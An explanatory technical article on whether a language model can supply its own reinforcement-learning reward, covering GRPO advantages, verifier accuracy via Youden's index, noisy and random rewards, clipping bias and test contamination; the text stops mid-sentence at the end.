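# Whether a Language Model Can Supply Its Own Reward Signal

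## On-policy training and where its reward comes from

On-policy reinforcement learning trains a language model on answers it has just produced. The model generates several answers to each question, a scorer gives each answer a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with higher rewards more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) credit large-scale training of this kind for the rise of models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

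The reward usually comes from a source outside the model, such as an answer key, a test program, or a person's preference. Some researchers have tried to get it from the model itself. Whether that can work depends on what the reward does in a training step and how closely the scores have to track answer quality.

### One training step

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A sampler draws one token, and the process repeats until the answer $y$ is complete. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The model being trained, viewed as this distribution over answers, is called the policy.

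Supervised fine-tuning, the older method, raises the probability of answers in a fixed dataset. On-policy training uses fixed prompts but samples answers from the current policy, and those answers become outdated as soon as the policy changes. In practice, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one to four parameter updates per batch of answers as common, so any updates after the first use answers from a slightly outdated policy.

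The aim is to maximise the average reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

If $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, $J$ is just the policy's average accuracy. To improve it, the optimiser needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in parameter space along which $J$ rises fastest. For a single prompt, $J$ is a sum over all possible answers of probability times reward, and only the probability depends on $\theta$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$,

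$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[\,r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own answers, so a handful of samples can estimate it. The estimate is noisy, and the standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, typically the average reward for that prompt. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because $\nabla \log \pi$ averages to zero over the policy's answers and so does any constant multiple of it. The result is the policy gradient in the form that Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, give:

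$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[\,A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,], \qquad A(x,y) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'}[\,r(x,y')\,].$$

The first factor, the advantage, is a number that sets the sign and size of the update. The second is the direction that makes answer $y$ more likely. The update therefore makes $y$ more likely if it was better than average and less likely if it was worse.

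The optimiser does not differentiate the reward. It uses only the number assigned to each finished answer, regardless of how that number was chosen, so the reward can come from an answer key, a panel of mathematicians or a coin toss.

### The group as its own yardstick

The average reward for a prompt is unknown, so the training software has to estimate it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the usual algorithm, trains a second network for the purpose, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which compares each answer with the others in its group. The software samples $G$ answers to one prompt, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and sets

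$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token of answer $i$ receives the same advantage. The full objective also limits how far one batch can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, but neither term depends on whether the answer is correct. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) later used groups of 16, with 32 questions and therefore 512 answers in each training step.

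Take a group of eight in which three answers are correct. The rewards are three ones and five zeros, the mean is 0.375, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{3 \times 5}/8 \approx 0.484$. Each correct answer gets $(1 - 0.375)/0.484 \approx +1.29$ and each incorrect one gets $(0 - 0.375)/0.484 \approx -0.77$. The pushes balance: three times 1.29 is five times 0.77, up to rounding. (Some software divides by $G-1$ when it computes a standard deviation, which gives about +1.21 and −0.72 instead. Nothing below depends on this.)

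Had only one of the eight been correct, it would have got +2.65 and the seven others −0.38 each, so a rare success gets a strong push. The update as a whole is nevertheless smaller. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that with $k$ correct answers out of $G$ the basic GRPO update for a prompt is exactly

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

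where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the averages of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the correct and the incorrect answers. The bracket points away from the failures and towards the successes. The multiplier $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards: 0.50 for an even split, 0.48 for three out of eight, 0.33 for one out of eight.

If none or all of the eight attempts succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning. This happens often when a problem is very easy or very hard for the policy. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all eight have the same outcome with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$, which is under 1 percent for $p = 0.5$ and about 66 percent for $p = 0.05$. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) concludes that problems at the edge of a model's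 ability, where new reasoning would be most useful, tend to yield no successful attempt to reinforce.

The calculation uses only the scores, not whether the answers are correct. If the scorer had accepted three wrong answers and rejected five right ones, the advantages would still have been +1.29 for the accepted answers and −0.77 for the rejected ones, and training would have moved the policy towards the wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of faulty scorers, say that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. A verifier here is anything that scores an answer, whether a program, a person, another model or the policy itself.

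### Pass@1 and pass@k

Two measures of success recur in this field, pass@1 and pass@k. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, and on-policy training maximises it when the reward is correctness. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. It comes from code generation, and Yue and colleagues extended it to every task with a checkable answer to find out which problems a model can solve given enough attempts.

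The obvious way to compute pass@k from an estimated pass@1 of $\hat{p}$ is $1-(1-\hat{p})^k$, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show that this estimate is biased. They sample $n \ge k$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and use

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the share of possible $k$-answer subsets that contain no correct answer. With the eight answers above, three of them correct, pass@1 comes to 0.375 and pass@2 to $1 - 10/28 \approx 0.64$, where the naive formula gives 0.61.

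Chen and colleagues also interpret pass@k as the score of a system in which an oracle that has the unit tests picks the best of $k$ answers. A model with a high pass@k can therefore be of little use to someone who can't tell which answer is good. Similarly, a correct answer in the group doesn't help training until a verifier marks it.

### Who or what does the marking

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, so that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two answers' scores. The model's scores then replace human comparisons, since people could not read every sample a training run produces.

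An answer key or a program can replace the reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open training recipe, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For a mathematics problem, the recipe's software extracts the final answer, compares it with the key, and gives a fixed reward only if they match. For an instruction with a checkable constraint, it runs a small function written for that constraint instead of using a key. *DeepSeek-R1* adds competition programming, where the verifier runs the submitted program against test cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds proof checkers, database lookups and the results of games, and says the key advantage of RLVR is that it has no reward model that could be wrong. Gupta and Joshi are less comfortable with this, since a checker is still software, and one that matches strings may reject "0.5" because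 the key has "1/2".

Where no program can check the answer, another language model can judge it, ideally a stronger one. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that its developers trained for this purpose, which writes out a verdict instead of giving only a score. For general questions, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers four times each, with the order shuffled, and trained a reward model on the 66,000 pairs that showed a clear preference. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 were trained from the same base model, so using a separate judge can still be close to having the policy judge itself.

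At the far end, the policy itself supplies the reward. Shafayat and colleagues reward each answer that matches the majority answer in its group. Other methods compute a score from the policy's probabilities, for instance from how confident the policy is. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) groups these methods together as intrinsic rewards. Developers can also prompt the policy to grade its own work.

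A reward counts as self-supplied here only if it uses neither the correct answer nor any other outside check, which excludes some rewards called "verifier-free". Gupta and Joshi point out that an ordinary verifiable reward combines a trusted reference with a checker, and that some newer rewards drop only one of the two. Majority voting takes the reference from the policy's own samples but still needs a rule for deciding when two answers match. Another method removes the checker by rewarding the policy according to the probability it assigns to the reference answer, so it still needs that answer.

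### Why self-supply is attractive

The simplest reason to have a model supply its own reward is that answer keys are scarce. The verifiable part of the *Tulu 3* recipe had roughly 30,000 prompts, and each needed a known answer or a purpose-built check. Shafayat and colleagues object that human-designed verifiers bring back the bottleneck that automatic rewards were supposed to remove. Many useful tasks can't have an answer key at all. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points to instructions where a reply can meet some requirements and miss others, so a single right-or-wrong mark is too coarse.

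On some tasks, humans cannot check the answer at all. Shafayat and colleagues argue that superhuman performance will eventually require training on problems whose solutions no human knows. If so, answer keys and human preferences will be of little help there. A self-supplied reward requires only prompts, and the majority-vote version adds almost no computation because the training software has to sample the group anyway.

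The hope is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Multiplying two primes is much easier than recovering them from their product, and something similar may hold for a model's mathematics or code. Researchers measure the benefit as a generator-verifier gap, the gain in accuracy from using a verifier's scores to filter or reweight a model's answers.

Unlike an answer key, which may contain information the policy lacks, a self-supplied reward adds no information beyond what went into the choice of prompts. Any improvement must therefore come from something already in the policy that its individual answers fail to express.

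### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The reward must separate good answers from bad, but it doesn't follow that the model must be able to do so. Let $V(x,y)$ be the verdict that sets the reward, and $D(x,y)$ the verdict the policy would reach about the same answer. $V$ must accept correct answers more often than incorrect ones, which means its Youden's index, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, must be above zero. The model's own ability to separate answers concerns $D$, but the policy gradient contains $V$ and not $D$.

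A policy that judges poorly might approve all eight answers in the earlier example, though only three are correct. If an answer key sets the reward, the policy's poor judgment doesn't affect the update. The correct answers get +1.29, the others get −0.77, and the policy moves towards the correct ones. If the policy sets the reward instead, all eight answers score 1, the standard deviation is zero, and the policy doesn't change. Only the source of the reward differs between the two cases. Conversely, a policy that could sort the eight answers perfectly would learn nothing if the reward came from a test suite that passes everything.

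So the two claims coincide only when the policy is the verifier, because $V$ and $D$ are then the same thing. The policy must also count as the verifier when its verdicts are indirect. Under a majority-vote reward, for example, the policy is never prompted to judge an answer, and its ability to discriminate is the tendency of its most frequent answer to be correct.

When a model supplies its own reward, the verifier also changes during training. The derivation above assumed that the reward does not depend on $\theta$, but a self-supplied reward does. In the procedure of Shafayat and colleagues, the software first computes the rewards and then takes an ordinary policy-gradient step as if they were fixed. The step is not computed to change the verifier, but it does so because the verifier and the policy share parameters.

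The second claim could still be true when the reward comes from outside. A policy that has learned to favour correct answers does distinguish them from incorrect ones in at least one sense, since it now gives them more probability. Training may also require some of this ability beforehand, but that is an empirical question. The formula shows only that the algorithm doesn't use the policy's own judgment of an answer unless someone makes that judgment the reward.

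## How accurate a reward must be for training to work

A verifier can misjudge a large share of answers and still improve a policy, as long as its Youden's index, $J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$, is above zero. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. (From here on, $J$ means this index and no longer the average reward.) A perfect verifier has a $J$ of 1. A coin toss has a $J$ of 0, and so does a verifier that accepts everything or nothing. If $J$ is negative, the verifier accepts a larger share of incorrect answers than of correct ones.

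### From error rates to advantages

Suppose that a fraction $a$ of the policy's answers to a prompt are correct. Suppose also that the verifier's mistakes are random, meaning that they depend on whether an answer is correct but not on its wording, format or length. (Errors that the policy can learn to trigger behave differently.) The reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, so the average reward equals the overall acceptance rate,

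$$q = a\,\text{TPR} + (1-a)\,\text{FPR} = \text{FPR} + aJ,$$

and the standard deviation of the reward is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$, as for any quantity that is always 0 or 1. Once GRPO has standardised the rewards, a correct answer in a large group has an expected advantage of $(\text{TPR}-q)/\sigma$ and an incorrect one $(\text{FPR}-q)/\sigma$. When one is subtracted from the other, $q$ cancels:

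$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{incorrect}] = \frac{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}.$$

For example, if 30 percent of the answers are correct and the verifier has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.4, then $J$ is 0.4. Accepted correct answers make up $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$ of the total and accepted wrong ones $0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.28$, so $q = 0.52$ and $\sigma \approx 0.50$. A correct answer gets +0.56 on average and an incorrect one −0.24, a gap of about 0.80. With a perfect verifier, $q$ would be 0.3, $\sigma$ about 0.46 and the gap about 2.18. The noisy verifier therefore pushes the policy in the same direction, but only a little over a third as strongly.

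This verifier looks useless by other measures. More than half of the answers it accepts are wrong, and its reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match what a correct answer key would give, is 66 percent. But reward accuracy is a poor guide whenever most answers are wrong, because a verifier can then score high by rejecting every answer. Here, doing so would score 70 percent and teach the policy nothing.

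In a small group the mean and standard deviation vary from sample to sample, so $J/\sigma$ is only an approximation, though its sign is still exact. Changing one answer's reward from 0 to 1 while the others stay the same always raises its advantage, so the kind of answer the verifier accepts more often has the higher expected advantage. Gupta and Joshi note that the signal shrinks by a factor of exactly $J$ if the software only subtracts the mean, and that dividing by the standard deviation adds the factor of $1/\sigma$.

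### From one step to a whole training run

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this from a single step to a whole run. In the simplest version of their model, the policy has only two options, a correct answer and an incorrect one, and a single number $z$ sets the chance of the correct one through $a = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Raising $z$ slightly changes $\log a$ at the rate $1-a$ and $\log(1-a)$ at the rate $-a$. Weighting each rate by how often that answer occurs and by its expected advantage gives the average push on $z$:

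$$a(1-a)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{incorrect}]\big) = a(1-a)\,\frac{J}{\sigma}.$$

A change in $z$ in turn changes $a$ at the rate $a(1-a)$. With learning rate $\eta$, accuracy therefore follows

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[a(1-a)\big]^2.$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive as long as the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Accuracy therefore climbs towards 1 if $J$ is above zero and falls towards 0 if $J$ is below zero. If $J$ is zero, accuracy has no systematic trend, though in a real run it still drifts randomly because each update uses a finite sample. A prompt that the policy never solves stays unsolved under any verifier, since $a = 0$ makes the expression zero.

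As long as $J$ is positive, training reaches the same end point with any verifier, and noise changes only the speed. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a $J$ of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. When they extend the model to many different correct and incorrect answers, the correct answer that was most likely at the start eventually replaces the other correct ones, so the shared end point is high accuracy with little variety.

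To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, to write Python programs. They checked each program with unit tests and flipped the pass-or-fail results at chosen rates. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, with groups of eight programs and no penalty for drifting from the original model. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent of the validation problems on the first attempt.

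| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate (1 − TPR) | Pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The sign of $J$ predicts well whether accuracy rises or falls. But the size of the collapse at $J = -0.1$ is odd, because a positive $J$ three times as large moved accuracy by only two or three points. Rad and colleagues suspect the cause is that the software cuts off over-long answers and gives them a reward of zero. As the policy deteriorates and its answers get longer, the verifier may reject more correct ones, and $J$ may fall below its nominal value.

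With the two verifiers that had a $J$ of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues take this as support for their analysis of late training, but that analysis implies the opposite. Under it, the policy's error rate eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but only in proportion to $1/t$ if it sometimes does, so false negatives should do more damage in the long run.

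The formula for a single step fits the result better. At 12.8 percent accuracy, the verifier with only false negatives gives few rewards, so $\sigma$ is about 0.19 and $J/\sigma$ about 1.56. For the verifier with only false positives, $\sigma$ is about 0.44 and $J/\sigma$ about 0.68. With groups of eight, the two values are closer, at roughly 0.75 and 0.60, because the verifier with only false negatives often rejects a whole group, and the policy learns nothing from that group. This rough calculation treats all problems as equally hard, but it suggests that when correct answers are rare, false positives harm training more than false negatives do, even at the same $J$.

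### Does noise change only the speed?

In the code experiment, every noisy run was still below the clean one after 1,410 steps, so the experiment can't show that noisy and clean runs end at the same point. Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would have ended.

In their theory, the claim also no longer holds once training includes a KL penalty, which penalizes drift from the reference model. The reward then raises accuracy only until the penalty offsets its effect. A smaller $J$ weakens that effect, so accuracy levels off at a lower value, however long training continues.

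Experiments with randomly flipped rewards have had mixed results. If a verifier gives the opposite of the right reward with probability $f$, then $\text{TPR} = 1-f$, $\text{FPR} = f$ and $J = 1-2f$. Flipping 40 percent of rewards leaves a $J$ of 0.2, and flipping half leaves a $J$ of 0. In the most encouraging of several such studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40 percent of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a common test of 500 competition mathematics problems, still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent without flips. When they flipped the rewards for 50 percent of the questions, the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts.

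The same researchers found that Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, collapsed at 30 percent flips. Its $J$ was 0.4, twice that of the Qwen model at 40 percent, so the flips should only have slowed learning. The two models differ in the equation only in their starting accuracy. But the equation describes the average effect of many small steps, while a real run takes a limited number of noisy ones. One plausible explanation is that a weak push in the right direction doesn't help a model that random updates have already thrown off course.

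The effect of reward errors also depends on how they are distributed within groups. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Plesner and colleagues, flipping all the rewards in up to 15 percent of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping the rewards of 10 percent of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Groups in which every answer is wrong probably explain part of the difference. Flipping all the rewards in such a group turns eight zeros into eight ones, so the advantages stay at zero. Flipping a single reward gives one wrong answer an advantage of +2.65, which pushes the policy strongly towards that answer. Over many groups these updates should cancel, since they don't consistently push towards any particular wrong answer, but each one adds noise from a prompt that would otherwise have contributed nothing.

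Under a fixed training budget, slower learning means a lower score. El Mansouri and colleagues, also in the survey, trained for a fixed number of passes over the data with a KL penalty. Randomly flipping rewards lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They had also switched off clipping, a safeguard that limits the size of updates, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the set-up may have caused part of the drop.

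"Rate, not fate" therefore reasonably describes an idealised run with a positive $J$, random errors, no KL penalty and unlimited time. In practice, the reward needs $J > 0$ to help on average, but that doesn't guarantee that a particular model will train stably or reach the score it would have reached with a clean reward.

### A coin toss as the reward

Training with a random reward has raised one model's accuracy, even though such a reward has a $J$ of zero and should teach nothing. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, by giving each answer a reward of 1 with probability one half, whatever it contained. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4 percent, compared with a rise of 29.1 points when the model was trained with the correct answer key.

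Other uninformative rewards also worked. Rewarding any answer that put something in a box, as the prompt had asked, gained 13.8 points. Rewarding only answers that matched a chosen wrong answer gained 24.1, although no correct answer could earn that reward and $J$ was therefore negative. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong labels were close to the truth, and that an answer had to be well organised to match one. If so, the errors were not random in the way the derivation of $J/\sigma$ requires, because the reward still favoured answers with some useful features.

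A reward decided by coin toss does not favour any feature of an answer. Shao and colleagues point out that when most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct, most of the penalised ones are too, and GRPO balances the two, so the share of correct answers among those rewarded does not explain why training helps. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove a general version of this. If each reward is independent of the prompt, the answer and everything earlier in training, and no other training decision uses the correct answers, then changing the definition of "correct" does not change the distribution of possible training runs. The improvement must therefore come from some combination of the optimiser, the prompts and what the policy could already do. The three main explanations researchers have proposed are a bias in the optimiser, leaked test problems,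 and the strength of the starting model.

### Clipping bias

Clipping applies to each token separately. Before each step on a batch, the software divides the token's current probability by its probability when the policy generated the answers. If this ratio is outside a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, and the advantage would push it further out, the token does not contribute to that update.

Under a coin-toss reward, updates that raise or lower a token's probability are equally likely and cancel on average. But once the probability has fallen by more than 20 percent, clipping blocks updates that would lower it further and not those that would raise it, so the net effect is upward. The reverse happens after a rise of more than 20 percent. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token that starts at a probability of 0.85. It would have to reach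 1.02 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so only the upward bias remains. Training therefore makes tokens the model already favors even more likely.

One such habit, writing Python code, is useful in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, 65 percent of the model's MATH-500 answers contained Python code, along with a guess at the output because the model couldn't run it. Shao and colleagues found that these answers were correct much more often than those without code. Coin-toss training raised the share with code to as much as 95.6 percent. Making the untrained model begin with a sentence announcing a Python solution raised its accuracy from 49.4 to 64.4 percent. The same opening lowered accuracy in the Llama and OLMo models, which either wrote no code or wrote it badly, and those models mostly failed to gain from spurious rewards.

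Shao and colleagues also removed the effect of clipping in three ways, such as taking only one step per batch so that the ratio stays at 1. None of these runs improved reliably over 650 steps. But unclipped training was very unstable, and some runs with other random seeds did reach high accuracy.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment on the same model and got nearly the opposite result. In their runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens at any time. They also derive a bound under which the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ordinary part averages to zero under random rewards, so a small correction that always favours likely tokens could still matter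 over hundreds of steps. The unclipped runs that improved are better evidence, because they show that a model can gain from random rewards without clipping.

### Leaked test problems

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had been trained on MATH-500 problems. They gave models the first 60 percent of each problem's text and asked for a continuation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 percent of the problems and gave the correct final answer for 53.6 percent. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a set of newer problems, Qwen's rate of exact completion dropped to zero. If the model has memorised many of the answers, training on random rewards might raise its score merely by making it retrieve them more reliably. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes an internal mechanism for this, in which spurious rewards switch Qwen2.5 from general reasoning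 to recalling stored answers.

To test their suspicion, Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, a set of randomly generated arithmetic expressions that could not have been in the training data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards caused a rapid collapse. These results agree with the theory of Rad and colleagues for positive, zero and negative $J$, respectively.

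The comparison somewhat favors the correct reward. The answers have many decimals and the model almost never gets them exactly right, so Wu and colleagues replaced the usual right-or-wrong reward with a score between 0 and 1 that rises as the answer gets closer. This score gave the model far more information than an ordinary answer key would have, which widens the difference between the correct reward and the coin toss but doesn't explain why the coin toss failed.

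The size of the original gain is also in doubt, because it depends on the starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat format, which wraps each question in fixed text, sharply lowers the untrained model's accuracy. Much of the apparent improvement only brings the model back to what it scores without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize *Spurious Rewards* and similar papers on related grounds. They argue that if training improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained one with a better prompt, which requires no training. The flip experiments may have the same weakness. Lv and colleagues reported a starting score of 4.82 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, while Shao and colleagues measured 41.6 percent for the same model. A good part of the gain under 40 percent noise may have come from the model learning how to present its answers.

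Leakage and a low baseline could together account for much of the result on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues' figures for AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, fit this explanation. On the 2024 problems, accuracy rose by 10.2 points with the coin-toss reward and 15.3 with the answer key. On the 2025 problems, which appeared after the models' training data ends, the answer key did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

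### The starting model

Chen and colleagues argue that leaked test questions are not the main cause. They saw comparable gains from random rewards in a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have been trained on the test, did not gain as much. The Llama result does not rule out leaks, because they report signs of contamination in both its base model and DeepSeek-R1. Still, the comparison suggests that exposure to the test is not enough to produce the gain.

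Their alternative is that a model benefits only if it is strong relative to the training problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME problems, which are harder than the original training set, its accuracy fluctuated without improving. The stronger QwQ-32B and the distilled Llama improved on the same data.

To explain this, Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the advantage that correct answers should receive is lost when rewards are random. If $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct, the expected loss is $n(G-n)/G$. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so it is smaller for a model that is usually right than for one that is right half the time.

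But $n(G-n)/G$ is also the total advantage that a perfect verifier would have given correct answers. Assigning rewards by coin toss reduces that total to zero on average for both strong and weak models, and the strong model loses less only because its total was smaller. The calculation may explain why stronger models train more smoothly under random rewards, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

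*Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that a model tolerates noisy rewards on tasks that suit its existing abilities, and that contamination alone does not explain this. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both improved on two reasoning tasks of this kind when trained with random rewards.

The most recent and best-controlled experiments are by Mao and colleagues, who trained successive checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of the open model OLMo-2-7B on synthetic arithmetic word problems, whose answers could not have leaked into its earlier training data. The checkpoint from the end of general pre-training gained 79.5 points on average from correct rewards and only 4.3 from random ones. The model's developers next trained it on more selective, task-focused text. A checkpoint from the start of that stage gained 26.8 points on average from random rewards, from a starting score of 13.5 percent.

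Individual results varied widely around that average. Four of the eight runs produced most of the gain, ending between 59.0 and 77.5 percent. Across the twelve checkpoints from the later stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

Mao and colleagues then tested whether the quality of the sampled answers explains the difference between checkpoints. They saved each checkpoint's answers with their coin-toss rewards, and trained both the earlier and the later checkpoint on each saved set. On the later checkpoint's answers, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. On the earlier checkpoint's answers, the later one gained 4.5 and the earlier one 0.6. Within each set, both checkpoints trained on the same number of wrong answers rewarded by luck, so Chen and colleagues' account can't explain why the later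 one gained more.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random tokens. When the prompt still asked the model to solve a mathematics problem, show its reasoning and finish in a set format, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5 percent to as high as 68.5 percent in some runs. Without that instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. Since the training prompts contained no problem to solve, training in the successful runs must have improved the model's use of skills it already had. Mao and colleagues allow that the change may be shallow, such as a more reliable way of producing answers. The 68.5 percent figure also comes from the best of 32 runs, which can't be identified without an answer key.

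### Where the dispute stands

None of the three explanations covers all the results. Contamination is well documented for Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 but can't explain gains on synthetic arithmetic. Clipping can favour existing habits, but models have also improved without it. A capable starting model seems necessary, though nobody has shown exactly how random updates bring out its ability or why the outcome varies so much between runs. In the first version of their paper, Shao and colleagues left the mechanism to future work. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they name clipping bias as the explanation, and they now say that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

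These results show that a higher score doesn't establish that the reward was informative. They are consistent with the rule that $J$ must be positive, because that rule concerns only what the reward contributes. A coin toss contributes nothing about correctness, and the equation of Rad and colleagues deliberately leaves out effects such as clipping, which vanish only in the limit of very small steps. This matters for self-supplied rewards because so much of the early work on them used Qwen models. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, rewarding agreement with the majority answer of the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised the MATH-500 score by 27.1 points, but a coin toss raised it by 21.4. The first gain is therefore much weaker evidence that a model can supply its own reward than it would seem without the comparison.

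## Testing whether a model judges its own answers better than chance

A policy that grades its own answers can supply a useful reward only if its Youden's index, $J$, on those answers is above zero. The most direct test is to show the model a question and its own answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and compare its verdicts with an answer key. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues ran this test on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, with about 7,200 trivia questions (*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, 2026). Gemma answered 75.5 percent correctly. It then accepted 98 percent of its correct answers and 68 percent of its wrong ones, which gives a $J$ of 0.30.

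Gemma therefore judges its own answers better than chance, even though it approves two-thirds of its errors. Researchers who tested models in other ways have concluded that models judge their own work poorly or cannot judge it at all. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the form of the question and in the score that guessing would earn.

### Chance levels

The chance level of a test is the score a judge can reach with no information about which answers are correct. It varies across common question formats.

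| Form | What the model does | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict | Accepts or rejects one answer | $J = 0$; raw accuracy depends on the mix of answers |
| Pairwise choice | Picks between a correct and an incorrect answer | 50% |
| Choice among $k$ options, one of them correct | Picks one option | $1/k$ |
| Choice among $k$ of its own samples | Picks one sample | The model's pass@1 |
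| Numerical score, or probability of "yes" | Rates one answer | AUC of 0.5 |

When a model chooses among its own samples, several or none of them may be correct, and a random pick is right as often as the average sample, which is the model's pass@1. A model with a pass@1 of 60 percent that picks a correct answer from four samples 58 percent of the time is therefore doing slightly worse than chance, even though chance would be only 25 percent if exactly one of the four were correct.

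A researcher can get a score by asking the model to state its confidence as a number, or by reading the probability it assigns to "yes" as the next token. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) uses "True" and "False" instead, and adds up the probabilities of several spellings of each, because "True" and "TRUE" may be different tokens.

The usual measure for such scores is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. (The letters stand for "area under the curve". The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold for accepting an answer moves, and $J$ is its height above the diagonal on which guessers lie.) A judge that only says yes or no produces many ties, and its AUC is

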